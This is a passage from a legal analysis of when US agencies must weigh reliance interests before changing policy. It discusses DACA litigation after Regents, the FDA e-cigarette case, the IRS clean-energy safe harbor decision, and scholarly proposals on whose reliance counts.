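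The Supreme Court declined to consider most of this because Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place and only explained why she thought it was sound. When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, the agency can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. A new decision can rest on new reasons, but the agency has to follow whatever procedure such a decision requires. Since Nielsen had not made a new decision, she was limited to Duke's reason, which was that DACA was unlawful. Duke had not weighed reliance, so Nielsen could not defend the decision by weighing it nine months later.

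Justice Kavanaugh objected that making DHS issue a new decision would be a useless formality, since everyone already knew what Nielsen thought. Roberts replied that the rule makes agencies accountable, because the public can respond to the real reasons for a decision when the agency makes it. He added that the rule gives people some confidence that officials did not invent those reasons to win a lawsuit. Three courts had already found flaws in Duke's explanation by the time Nielsen wrote hers.

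Fishman reports another explanation of the ruling, from the Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson, who thinks Roberts objected that the administration tried to "pass the buck" by claiming the law forced it to end a popular program, instead of openly calling the program bad policy. This fits the Court's treatment of both memoranda. Duke had presented the rescission as legally required, and Nielsen took responsibility for a policy choice only after the courts had intervened, without making a new decision.

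As a result, the Court never ruled on whether Nielsen's paragraph on reliance would have been enough in a new decision. The paragraph had the right form, since she acknowledged the reliance and said that other considerations outweighed it, but it dealt only briefly with the plans of 700,000 people.

### What happened to DACA after the ruling

When the Court sent the matter back to DHS to "consider the problem anew", seven months remained in President Trump's first term. Justice Alito complained, in a passage Fishman quotes, that the Court had prevented the rescission "during an entire Presidential term" without holding that DACA could not be rescinded.

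On July 28, 2020, Chad Wolf, then the acting secretary of DHS, withdrew the Duke and Nielsen memoranda instead of trying again to rescind DACA outright. While he reconsidered the program's future, DHS would reject first-time applications and renew existing grants for one year rather than two. Wolf reasoned that people who had never held DACA had little or no reliance on it, while existing recipients could keep renewing. This was much closer to what the Court had asked for, because he separated groups by what they stood to lose.

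In November 2020 Nicholas Garaufis, a federal judge in New York, held that Wolf had not lawfully become acting secretary and so had no authority to issue the memorandum. As a result, no court had to decide whether Wolf had weighed reliance interests well enough. In December Garaufis ordered DHS to accept new applications again and to return to two-year renewals.

Texas and other states had meanwhile sued to have DACA itself declared unlawful. Andrew Hanen, the federal judge in Texas who had blocked DAPA, ruled for them in July 2021 and barred DHS from approving new applications. He put his ruling on hold for the nearly 650,000 people already in the program, according to TRT World's *US federal judge rules DACA unlawful, blocks new applicants*. Although he found the program unlawful, Hanen reasoned that it would be unfair to end it suddenly because recipients, their employers and others had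 come to rely on it.

The Biden administration tried to strengthen DACA's legal basis by replacing the 2012 memorandum with a binding rule. DHS proposed the rule in September 2021, received more than 16,000 comments and issued the final version in August 2022. It cited *Regents* and treated the plans that recipients, families, employers and schools had made in reliance on DACA as a reason to continue the program. DHS also considered and rejected forbearance without work permits, the option Duke had overlooked. But it included a clause stating that forbearance should survive if a court struck down the work permits.

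In September 2023 Hanen held that, despite the new procedure, the rule had the same legal defects as the original policy (Catholic Legal Immigration Network, *FAQ*, 2024). He again left existing recipients' renewals in place.

On January 17, 2025, the Fifth Circuit agreed that DACA was unlawful but limited its ruling to Texas, the only state to show that DACA had injured it (Varona, 2025, *5th Circ. Finds DACA Unlawful, Limits Ruling To Texas*). Renewals could continue nationwide for the time being. The court sent the case back to Hanen to decide when and how to separate work permits from DACA in Texas, according to *DACA Updates* (2025), a guide for recipients from the advocacy group Immigrants Rising. Recipients there may therefore end up with forbearance but no permission to work. DHS could have avoided the *State Farm* problem by considering that arrangement in 2017, although the arrangement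 would have done little for recipients whose plans depended on a salary.

In late 2026 Hanen had still not issued his order. Texas elected a new attorney general that November, and the National Law Review's *DACA Update* says he is unlikely to continue the state's lawsuit after he takes office in January 2027. The Trump administration told the court in 2025 it planned to resume processing first-time applications, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Accept Immigrant Dreamer DACA Requests After 4-Year Freeze*, but the blocked applications and the passage of time have already reduced the program to about 500,000 people.

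The second Trump administration has not formally moved to end DACA. Doing so would be harder than in 2017, because the program now rests on a binding rule, which DHS would normally have to repeal through notice and comment. But recipients' protection has weakened in other ways. In April 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department's appeals body for deportation cases, ruled that DACA status alone does not justify ending deportation proceedings. KIOS's *Justice Department makes it easier to deport those with DACA status* (2026) also cites a letter in which the homeland security secretary reported that officers had arrested 261 recipients between January and November 2025 and that the government had deported 86.

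DHS has also been slow to renew. *Texas DACA recipients fearful as protected status expires* (Santos Cid, 2026) describes postponed appointments that leave people without status or a work permit while they wait. Santos Cid interviewed Itzayana Mondragón, who joined DACA in 2016, became a nurse and bought a small farm near Austin with her husband in about 2024. The challengers in *Regents* described similar plans. But DHS issues no memorandum ending the policy when it delays an appointment, so a court has no rescission to set aside for failing to consider such plans.

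DACA recipients can still invoke the program's regulations in individual cases. In March 2026 a federal judge in Sacramento ordered the government to bring back Maria de Jesus Estrada Juarez, a motel chain's regional manager who had held DACA since 2013 and whom DHS had deported to Mexico the month before. The judge found that DHS had violated her protections under the DACA regulations and her constitutional right to due process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge orders return of California DACA recipient deported to Mexico* (2026). Because DHS had broken a rule that was still in force, Estrada Juarez did not have to show how she had relied on DACA or how much weight her reliance deserved.

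## What makes reliance serious enough to count

An agency that changes its policy must consider "serious" reliance interests, but the Supreme Court has never defined the word. It has decided case by case whether particular people's reliance was serious, and in *Regents* it left the answer to the agency. The decisions turn mainly on five questions:

- Did the agency have a definite policy?
- Did someone act because of it?
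- Was it reasonable to act on it?
- What would that person lose if the policy changed?
- Is the reliance still live, so that keeping the policy or softening the change would still prevent a loss?

No court has adopted this list as a test, and judges rarely go through all of it. If there was no policy, or no one acted because of it, an agency has no reliance to consider. How reasonable the reliance was and how much the person would lose are matters of degree, so they mostly affect how much weight the reliance deserves.

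### Reliance, hope, prediction and benefit

Suppose the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announces that a wind farm qualifies for a tax credit once its developer has spent five percent of the total cost. A developer who then orders turbines early to reach five percent has relied on the announcement. A developer who bought land a year earlier, hoping the IRS would adopt such a rule, had no policy to rely on. One who stops at three percent because the IRS seldom audits wind farms is relying on a prediction about enforcement rather than on the announcement. And one who had already paid for its turbines when the IRS made the announcement benefits from the policy but did nothing because of it.

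All four might be worse off if the IRS withdrew the announcement, but only the developer that ordered early would lose something because it had trusted the agency. Even that developer's reliance can end. Once it has finished the wind farm and collected the credit, it loses nothing from a change that applies only to later projects.

### What the FDA told e-cigarette makers

A policy is harder to tell from a prediction when the agency has hedged, as in the Supreme Court case *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Since 2009 a company has needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse unless the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which means weighing the smokers who might quit against the nonsmokers who might start. In 2016 the agency extended this requirement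 to e-cigarettes, which made most of those already on sale illegal, but it held off enforcing the law while companies applied. A federal court set an application deadline of September 9, 2020, and more than 500 companies sought permission for over 6.5 million products.

In the two years before the deadline, FDA officials explained in meetings and long guidance documents what an application should contain. At a 2018 public meeting, the agency assured companies that it would require no specific studies. In 2019 it wrote that it would not insist on long-term studies, because e-cigarettes were new and little research might exist. Companies could use alternatives such as reviews of published research, and could choose which products to compare theirs with if they explained the choice. In April 2020 the FDA announced that it would focus enforcement on flavored e-cigarettes with cartridges, and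 predicted little effect on small firms that mainly sold other kinds. It also kept urging companies to submit marketing plans showing how they would keep their products away from minors, information it called "critical" in a proposed rule.

Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, the two companies in the case, made liquids for refillable e-cigarettes in flavors such as Killer Kustard Blueberry. They and similar companies jointly paid for a review of the scientific literature. Vapetasia added a survey in which about 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. Both companies submitted marketing plans with age checks and quantity limits.

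In 2021 the FDA turned both companies down. Neither had submitted a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to products by chance, or a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. The FDA did not think their other evidence was robust enough to show that sweet flavors had benefits over tobacco flavor. The agency also decided not to evaluate their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency". The companies argued that the FDA had told them one thing and done another. The full Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out its decision in April 2025.

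### Why hedged guidance was not a policy

Justice Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, acknowledged that companies may have come away expecting an easier standard. He described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sotomayor rejected that description in a separate opinion. She thought the agency had reasonably left companies some flexibility and that the need for rigorous evidence should not have surprised them. But to show that the FDA had changed its policy, the companies had to point to a commitment it broke, and Alito found it hard to locate any specific commitments on scientific evidence in "all this verbiage".

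The FDA had said that evidence other than trials and cohort studies might be enough, but only if it was rigorous and relevant to the company's own product. In the 2019 guidance, it had called literature reviews "a less robust form of support". The companies' review gave them even weaker support, since it concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether flavors help people stop smoking.

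The FDA had never explicitly told companies to compare sweet flavors with tobacco flavor. The Court still found no change, because the requirement was a predictable extension of the agency's advice. The FDA had recommended comparisons between liquids and had repeatedly expressed concern about the appeal of sweet flavors to the young. The Court also took the many flavor comparisons in the companies' own applications as strong evidence that they knew what the FDA wanted. This argument is less convincing, because the Court's examples were surveys of the flavors that users preferred. They show that the companies expected flavor to matter, but not that they knew how strong their evidence would have to be.

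The companies' best evidence came from internal FDA memoranda. In the first, dated July 9, 2021, officials called the lack of a trial or cohort study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to refusal. The second, in August, allowed for other kinds of study, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later, just before turning the companies down. The FDA told the Court that the memoranda had played no part in its decisions. The Court accepted this because judges presume that agencies act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. People who suspect that an agency has quietly changed its policy will rarely have evidence that strong.

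In *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Erika Lietzan objects that the FDA developed its policy as it went instead of issuing regulations. She argues that this practice undermines the rule of law because companies have to piece the rules together from whatever they can learn about individual decisions. The Court's decision also gives agencies a reason to hedge, because an agency must explain itself if it abandons a clear standard but can list many possibilities and choose among them later at little legal risk.

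The FDA had been definite only about the marketing plans. The Fifth Circuit found that the agency had been wrong to ignore them, and the FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding. It argued that the error was harmless, because it had since reviewed practically identical plans from other companies and refused those applications too. The Court held that the Fifth Circuit had taken too narrow a view of when an agency's error is harmless, and told it to reconsider the question. In effect, the dispute is about what the companies lost. If no marketing plan could have saved their applications, they lost the money they spent writing the plans, and perhaps the chance to spend it on better studies.

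### Why a belief about enforcement did not qualify

The companies also argued that the 2020 guidance had led them to expect gentler treatment for refillable products than for cartridges. The Supreme Court again found no change. The FDA had put flavored cartridges first, but its priorities also included any product whose marketing was likely to attract minors. Even if the agency had changed its position, it had a good reason, because young people had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposable e-cigarettes, which suggested that the flavor attracted them more than the device.

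The Court then held that the companies had no serious reliance interest at stake. At most, the guidance had led them to believe that the FDA was more likely to approve their products than cartridges, and a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not count. The Court wrote that earlier cases had set "a much higher bar" and gave the decades of industry reliance in *Encino* as an example. Triton and Vapetasia could not have built up similar reliance, because the FDA turned them down in its first wave of decisions under a new power.

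The Court reasoned that the companies were only predicting what the FDA would do, and that the guidance was new. A company that had sold refillable liquids for decades under the same priorities would have no claim under the first reason, but might have one under the second. The first reason is better, because an agency that announces whom it will pursue first has not told everyone else that their conduct is legal.

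Reliance on enforcement discretion can still count. DACA was also a decision not to enforce the law, and in *Regents* the Court required DHS to assess whether people had relied on it. The difference is that DHS had approved each recipient individually for a stated period and notified them, whereas Triton and Vapetasia had only a general document about where the FDA would concentrate its efforts.

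In a footnote, the Court left open the much larger question of whether the change-in-position doctrine applies when an agency departs from nonbinding guidance. Both sides had assumed that it does, so the Court assumed it too, "without deciding". It said it had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions that agencies had taken more formally, and it named *Regents* as an exception. The footnote does not mention that the dealers in *Encino* had relied on an opinion letter and a handbook. If the Court decides that the doctrine does not cover guidance, people who plan around such documents will lose most of the protection that *Encino* seemed to give them.

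### The clean-energy tax credits

Fourteen months later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nonetheless applied the doctrine to guidance. In *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), she found serious reliance on a test much like the one in the wind-farm example. Congress has long given tax credits to wind and solar projects. Because these projects take years to build, Congress came to set deadlines for starting construction rather than finishing it. In 2013 the IRS announced that a developer could meet such a deadline by starting significant physical work or by spending at least five percent of the project's cost. Either way, the developer then had to make continuous progress. The IRS reaffirmed both methods in 12 more notices by the end of 2022, while Congress repeatedly created or extended credits without asking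 the IRS to change the methods.

In July 2025 Congress cut short the two main tax credits for wind and solar. A project now had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or be in operation by the end of 2027. President Trump then ordered the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, to restrict "broad safe harbors". In August the IRS withdrew the five percent test for all wind projects and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts. The IRS gave its reasons in one paragraph, saying the change would stop developers from getting around the deadline and manipulating their eligibility.

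The government argued that nobody could have relied seriously on the old test, because the credits dated only from 2022. The judge said this framed the question at "the wrong level of generality". Developers had relied on the IRS's definition of beginning construction, which was 12 years old and applied to many credits. The IRS had called it "an established, defined concept in tax law" in January 2025, and had "actively invited" people to rely on it by restating it so often. A policy's age can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes it. The e-cigarette companies could not have made this argument, since the FDA had no older practice of licensing such products.

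The judge cited no developer's accounts and had little evidence of what developers had actually done. Under the five percent test, they typically pay equipment deposits and sign procurement agreements, according to the National Law Review's *Court Restores 5% Safe Harbor for Wind and Solar* (2026). She based her finding of serious reliance on the IRS's repeated notices, Congress's acceptance of them, and letters to the Treasury from groups such as the Data Center Coalition. The groups wrote that taxpayers had relied on the two methods for more than 12 years, and some warned that a sudden change would strand money already invested.

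Statements from the plaintiffs gave a few concrete examples, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted:

- Tam Hunt, a lawyer and consultant, was advising on two solar and battery projects that planned to use the five percent test to qualify for credits worth several million dollars. After the IRS withdrew the test, his client put both into "hibernation".
- Woven Energy, which helps Native American tribes develop energy projects, had several clients with similar plans and expected to spend much more staff time redesigning their projects.
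- Hopi Utilities Corporation, which the Hopi tribal government set up, had spent five percent of one solar project's estimated cost by December 2025. It was paying for faster reviews and extra legal work so that it could start physical construction in time.

Hopi Utilities most resembles the developer who orders turbines early, but December 2025 was four months after the IRS withdrew the test. The company could not have been relying on the old policy when it spent money after August, though it may have hoped that a court would restore the policy. The judge also dismissed the company from the case because it could challenge the IRS by suing for a tax refund. Hunt's client and Woven's customers had made plans around the test, but a plan nobody has spent money on yet is closer to an expectation than to a loss.

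The judge's conclusion is still reasonable. A large industry is unlikely to have ignored a test that the IRS had repeated for 12 years, and the commenters had told the IRS about their reliance before it acted. The Supreme Court accepted similarly general evidence in *Encino*. In both cases, a clear, long-standing policy made up for the lack of detail about how anyone had relied on it. Triton and Vapetasia, by contrast, could show exactly what they had paid for and submitted, but mostly could not show that the FDA had made a commitment.

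Whether it was reasonable to rely on the test also depends on when a developer spent its money. A company that bought equipment in 2024 had good reason to trust the IRS. After the president's order in July 2025, developers knew the test might disappear. But in the law that cut the credits short, Congress had told the IRS to use rules similar to its existing ones for related restrictions on foreign suppliers. Senator Charles Grassley said Congress had meant to give wind and solar projects a year's transition under the guidance then in force.

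The judge found that the IRS had not explained how spending five percent amounted to manipulation, or why it rejected narrower measures that commenters had suggested, such as new audit procedures. She set the notice aside for everyone on June 6, 2026, four weeks before the deadline for beginning construction, so developers still had time to rely on the five percent test, but not much. The decision restored the test unless a higher court stayed or reversed it, as Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Guidance Limiting Grandfathering Safe Harbor* (2026) told the firm's clients. Another law firm, Kean Miller, warned that developers who relied solely on the restored test could lose their credits if a higher court reversed the decision after the deadline. A developer who spent its five percent that June was therefore relying on a policy that it knew might not last, although it may have had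 no other way to qualify.

### Relying on a policy that was never lawful

The developers may also have relied on a misreading of the statute. Jack Townsend, a tax lawyer, argues in Federal Tax Procedure's *D.C. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Limiting Test for Clean Energy Credit* (2026) that the IRS can repeal one notice with another but must give a reasoned explanation. He adds that if the agency's new interpretation is the best reading of the statute, it should apply from the statute's effective date. On that view, if a court decided that construction begins only with physical work, the five percent test would have been wrong since 2013.

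In his dissent in *Regents*, Justice Thomas argued that reliance is irrelevant when an agency ends a program that it had no power to create. In his view, if DHS had kept DACA because people relied on it, DHS would have been using an unlawful power again, and a court would have had to set that decision aside too. This is a strong argument against keeping an unlawful program permanently. It is a weaker argument against considering reliance at all, because officials ending a program must still choose the date, order and exceptions, and some of those choices may be lawful.

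Chief Justice Roberts answered for the majority that DHS still had to consider reliance because it had choices about forbearance and how to wind the program down. In his view, a policy's illegality can reduce the weight of reliance on it, perhaps to nothing, but the agency has to make that judgment.

The majority did not decide what happens when the whole policy is unlawful and the statute leaves the agency no choice. It did not have to, because forbearance might have been lawful on its own. It also did not say how long an agency may continue an unlawful program to give people time to adjust. Trial judges have some power to delay the effect of their own orders, as Judge Hanen did for existing DACA recipients, but that does not settle whether an agency could do the same without a court's permission.

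The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, addressed a related problem in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The IRS had agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement the addresses of undocumented taxpayers. The challengers claimed that the IRS had changed its position, without explanation, on whether this was legal. The court refused to block the agreement. Judge Edwards wrote that the statute clearly allowed the IRS to share addresses, and that the challengers had not identified a final agency action that a court could review.

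He then argued more broadly from *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. If a court concludes that a statute clearly supports the agency's new interpretation, he reasoned, the agency has nothing left to explain, and sending the case back for a better explanation would be "a useless formality". He also wrote that *Loper Bright* had upended the basis for challenging changed interpretations, which some readers took as a threat to the change-in-position doctrine itself.

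In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*, Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues for a narrower reading, in which the decision covers only changes in how an agency interprets a statute that leaves it no discretion. If Congress tells an agency to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" safety standards, he argues, the agency must still explain a change and consider reliance. Shaw also thinks that agencies must still consider how to phase out a policy, as *Regents* requires, to the extent that they have a choice. His reading seems right, because Edwards reasoned that the IRS had nothing to decide, which isn't true of an agency that can choose between several lawful policies or several ways of ending one.

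Even on this narrow reading, *Centro* could matter to the clean-energy developers. The statute makes the credits depend on when construction "begins". If the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from Kollar-Kotelly's court, decided that the word can mean only physical work, reliance on the five percent test would no longer be a reason to set the IRS's notice aside. But if "begins" leaves the IRS room to choose a test, the agency must explain its choice and consider the developers' reliance. Kollar-Kotelly treated the notice as such a choice.

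### Thresholds that courts have not set

Neither *Encino* nor the later decisions settled how long a policy must last before reliance on it becomes serious. The 1978 letter was 33 years old when the Labor Department abandoned it, and the five percent test was 12 years old. DACA was five years old when DHS tried to end it, and the Supreme Court still required the department to assess whether recipients had relied on it. The "decades" the Court mentioned in the e-cigarette case therefore cannot be a minimum for considering reliance at all. Courts have not set a minimum loss either, in dollars or as a share of income.

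Courts also have not settled how much proof of reliance people need. Comments from trade associations were enough in *Encino* and in the tax-credit case, but both involved old, well-known policies. Someone who relied on a newer or vaguer policy would be wise to keep records of what they did and why.

It is unclear who decides whether reliance is serious. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court said the agency had to assess the strength of people's reliance before a court did. Yet in *Encino* and the tax-credit case, judges found serious reliance themselves, and in the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court rejected the companies' claim without sending it back to the FDA. These decisions may be compatible if courts settle obvious cases and leave closer ones to agencies, but the Supreme Court has not announced such a rule.

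The table compares the answers in four cases, with the companies' two claims about enforcement and marketing plans in separate columns.

| Question | *Encino* (2016) | *Regents* (2020) | *Wages and White Lion* (2025): enforcement | *Wages and White Lion* (2025): marketing plans | *Oregon Environmental Council* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite policy? | Yes: a 1978 letter and a 1987 handbook | Yes: the 2012 memorandum | No: only a list of priorities | Yes: the FDA called the plans "critical" | Yes: 13 notices since 2013 |
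| Action because of it? | Dealers negotiated pay plans | Recipients studied, worked and bought homes, according to the challengers | The Court did not examine this | The companies wrote and submitted plans | Developers invested, according to commenters |
| Reasonable? | The Court accepted that it was | The Court left this to DHS | No: the companies were only predicting what the FDA would do | The Court did not decide | Yes: the IRS had invited reliance |
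| Possible loss | The cost of new pay plans, and back pay | Work permits and protection from deportation | A better chance of approval | Little, if no plan could have saved an application | Tax credits and money already invested |
| Still live? | Yes: the pay plans were in use | Yes, for people who still hoped to renew | The Court did not discuss this | The Court did not discuss this | Yes, until the July 4, 2026 deadline |
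| Result | The Court found the explanation inadequate | The Court found the rescission arbitrary | The Court found no serious reliance | The Court sent the question of harmless error back | The judge set the notice aside |

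## Whose reliance counts: regulated parties, benefit recipients and third parties

The car dealers in *Encino* owed duties under the overtime law, and the DACA recipients in *Regents* got their status from DHS. Many others plan around a policy without any such tie to the agency. A hospital might train a nurse because she has a work permit, or a city might plan its bus routes using census figures. If the policy changes, these third parties can lose as much as the people it covers, but courts and scholars disagree about whether the agency has to consider them.

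### Three groups

Vester explains that scholars usually divide the people affected by an agency's action into three groups. Regulated parties are people or firms that a policy directly subjects to duties or liability, such as a dealership that has to pay overtime. Benefit recipients receive a payment, permit or status directly from an agency. Regulatory beneficiaries, or third parties, gain indirectly from a policy aimed at someone else. The insurers in *State Farm* were regulatory beneficiaries. Standard 208 placed duties only on car makers, but insurers had already begun to offer discounts on cars with passive restraints.

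DACA recipients were regulated parties because immigration law applies to them directly and DHS can deport them. They were also benefit recipients because DHS had given them a reprieve from deportation and, as Canaparo (2021) notes, access to federal benefits. Their spouses, schools and employers were regulatory beneficiaries.

The distinction affects how people can sue. In *Corner Post* (2024), a case about the deadline for challenging agency rules, the Supreme Court distinguished the groups by the relief a court could give them. A DACA recipient can contest her own deportation order and argue that the policy behind it is unlawful. Her employer will never receive such an order, so it can challenge only the policy as a whole.

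To do that, the employer needs standing, which means showing that the policy has injured it or soon will, and that a court can provide a remedy. The Roosevelt Institute's *Solving Standing's Corporate Bias* (2021) argues that this requirement favors regulated companies, which can almost always show an injury, over the workers, students and consumers whom regulations are meant to help. However, standing does not prove reliance. A restaurant that loses its cook when DACA ends is injured even if it had never heard of the program, but it relied on DACA only if it acted because of it, such as by paying for the cook's training.

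### The Supreme Court's early focus on regulated parties

Before 2020, the Supreme Court's decisions on agencies' duty to consider reliance concerned regulated companies. Vester thinks the Court had confused reliance with fair notice, the principle that the government should not punish people for conduct it had not clearly forbidden. In *Smiley*, Justice Scalia cited two cases about penalizing companies after a policy change to support his remark about "legitimate reliance". In *Encino*, Justice Kennedy stressed that dealers might owe back pay. Only regulated parties face that kind of liability, so if reliance matters only because of fair notice, nobody else has a claim.

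But reliance also matters because people need to make contracts and investments even though agencies can change their policies, and this applies to the hospital as much as to the dealership. Vester adds that other legal rules, such as the overtime law's safe harbor, already limit retroactive penalties. He is right that a duty to consider reliance would add little if it only repeated those protections.

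A 2016 dissent by Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, shows how closely judges tied reliance to the party the agency had dealt with. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had revoked a coal company's permission to discharge dredged material at certain sites, after the company had spent millions of dollars preparing to mine. The court ruled for the EPA because the company had not pressed its reliance argument clearly enough. Kavanaugh criticized the EPA for ignoring the costs to the company, miners and local businesses, but he discussed only the company's reliance.

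The Supreme Court had a chance to consider third parties' reliance in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. The department had long avoided the question because it wanted more responses and a more accurate count. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and cities sued.

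The trial court described at length how state and local governments depended on an accurate census. Some state constitutions require the use of census data, and the federal government distributes money according to population. Nielsen, a data company, told the Supreme Court that its projections also depended on accurate census figures. It had invested heavily in them and had many contracts that depended on the results.

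The Supreme Court held that the states had standing because an undercount could cost them federal money, but it did not discuss whether they or Nielsen had a reliance interest. Five justices thought Ross's decision would have been reasonable if the Voting Rights Act had been his real reason. The Court sent the matter back to the department only because it found that his stated reason was a pretext, and the administration then dropped the question.

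Vester takes the Court's silence as evidence that it did not yet protect regulatory beneficiaries' reliance. His reading is fair, but the states' reliance claim was weaker than he suggests. They had planned around accurate census figures, but it is hard to name a plan that depended on the form lacking a citizenship question. The Court did consider how the question would affect accuracy, and four justices thought Ross had handled that issue badly. Calling the same concern "reliance" might not have changed any votes.

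### What *Regents* said about families, schools and employers

A year later, in *Regents*, Chief Justice Roberts listed the challengers' "noteworthy concerns", which included the effects on recipients' families, schools and employers, and the taxes that states might lose. Vester reads this passage as the first time the Supreme Court required an agency to acknowledge the reliance of regulatory beneficiaries.

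Haiyun Damon-Feng (2024), in *Administrative Reliance*, warns that loose use of the doctrine lets partisan litigants block policy changes. According to Vester, she thinks the reasoning in *Regents* depended on the reliance of the people DACA regulated. Roberts's wording is compatible with her view. He attributed the claims about employers and tax revenue to the challengers, with phrases such as "they tell us". The transition measures he suggested, such as later end dates for students and soldiers, were all for recipients. He never said whether Duke's decision would have been arbitrary if she had considered the recipients carefully and ignored everyone else.

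At the oral argument, however, Justice Breyer treated third parties' reliance as a separate matter. From his count of the briefs, he listed 66 healthcare organizations, 210 educational associations and 129 religious organizations, among others, whose interests he said were "not quite the same" as those of the recipients. DHS also took the broader view in its 2021 proposal for a binding DACA rule, saying it had considered the reliance of even recipients' neighbors and the states' other residents. DHS may have been cautious because it had just lost in the Supreme Court, so the proposal does not prove that the law required it to consider these interests.

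*Regents* therefore supports Vester's reading but does not settle the matter. An agency would be unwise to ignore an obvious group of third parties, but the Supreme Court has not yet set aside a policy change solely because an agency ignored one.

### Ways of deciding who counts

Vester defends the broader duty but accepts that no agency could answer every person whom a policy indirectly helps. From the lower courts' decisions since *Regents*, he derives four conditions that a regulatory beneficiary's reliance should meet:

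- It is concrete, meaning that an investment or a property-like interest backs it.
- Many people share it.
- The amount at stake is substantial.
- The agency could have foreseen it when it changed course.

The reliance of hospitals that had paid to train nurses with DACA work permits would probably count, but not that of a shopkeeper who merely expected the nurses to keep buying lunch.

Damon-Feng would instead have courts first ask whether the claim rests on a right, status or benefit that the agency had previously granted. A DACA recipient's claim rests on her own deferred action and work permit, while the hospital's rests only on what DHS gave the nurse. The law professor Jill Family, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell in 2023, explained that this filter would keep the focus on people to whom the government had made a commitment, and away from "attenuated and diffuse" interests.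 Damon-Feng speaks of privileging claims based on prior grants, which may leave some room for others.

Her approach fits the main reason for protecting reliance: the agency led someone to expect a policy to continue. Courts can also apply it using the agency's own documents. But the line it draws fits employers awkwardly. A work permit exists so that employers can lawfully hire its holder, and DHS should expect them to do so. A hospital that trained a nurse after checking her permit relied on an official document in the way DHS intended.

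In *Misplaced Reliance* (2023), Landyn Rookard argues that if anyone's reliance should matter, it is that of a program's intended beneficiaries. According to Vester, Rookard thinks protecting regulated parties gives agencies perverse incentives. He wants courts to return to the close review that the D.C. Circuit practiced from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, when its judges worried that industry had captured the agencies. In 1984, for example, that court struck down NHTSA's suspension of a tire-wear grading program. Congress had created the program for consumers, and the agency had not considered fixing it.

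Vester objects that Rookard's test conflicts with *Regents*, since DHS did not create DACA to help employers or raise tax revenue. He adds that it is often hard to say whom a law was meant to help. The test would also have helped little in *Encino*. The overtime law is meant to benefit workers, but the service advisors stood to gain from the new rule, and the dealerships bore the losses.

*Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (Engelberg-Nolan 2026) agrees with Damon-Feng that partisan litigants can exploit the doctrine, but also sees it as a powerful tool for noncitizens with temporary forms of status like DACA. It proposes giving priority to people, especially those with little or no influence on a policy before the agency adopts it. Their lack of influence is a good reason for a court to look more closely at whether the agency overlooked them, but it is a poor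 test of reliance. A person with no influence may not have acted on the policy at all, while a well-connected company may have built a factory because of it.

All of these proposals concern people who could lose something fairly definite. Blake Emerson goes further and argues that people can also rely on guidance for official recognition of their status or the harms they suffer. Eskridge, in *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, likewise describes societal reliance, in which society adapts to people's legal entitlements. Vester's requirement that reliance be concrete would exclude much of this reliance. The requirement follows *Dobbs* (2022), where the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and looked for "very concrete" reliance of the kind found in property and contract cases.

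### Texas and the Migrant Protection Protocols

States have pushed the broader reading of *Regents* furthest. In December 2018 DHS announced the Migrant Protection Protocols, often called Remain in Mexico, under which it sent some migrants back to Mexico to wait for their immigration hearings. The Biden administration suspended the program in January 2021 and ended it that June. Texas and Missouri sued, although the program placed no duties on them and gave them no payment or permit. A trial judge in Texas ruled that DHS had failed to consider the states' reliance and ordered it to restart the program. The Fifth Circuit (2021) upheld his decision in December, holding that DHS's failure to address reliance was enough on its own to invalidate the termination.

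The evidence showed that ending the program would cost Texas money because more migrants would enter the state. Some would apply for driver's licenses, and Texas would also spend more on healthcare. The state estimated that each additional 10,000 license applicants would cost it about $2 million every two years. The Fifth Circuit reasonably treated these costs as injuries that gave Texas standing. But they are costs of the new policy, like a new dealership's overtime in *Encino*, and Texas would have paid them even if it had never planned around the program.

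To show reliance, Texas needed to identify something it had done because it expected the program to continue. The Fifth Circuit said the state had made budget decisions on that basis, but Vester points out that neither court said which ones or how much money they involved. He still thinks Texas could probably have proved its claim. DHS had signed an agreement with the state acknowledging that policy changes did the most harm when Texas had set its budget "months or years in advance". The agreement is good evidence that DHS could foresee the harm, though an outgoing administration could use such agreements to create evidence for friendly states.

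Damon-Feng's filter would make Texas's claim much harder to bring, because DHS had granted Texas no right or benefit through the program. Engelberg-Nolan's approach would also give the claim little weight, because a state that negotiates agreements with DHS has influence. Rookard's test is less helpful here, because Texas could argue that a program to reduce the number of migrants entering from Mexico was meant to benefit border states.

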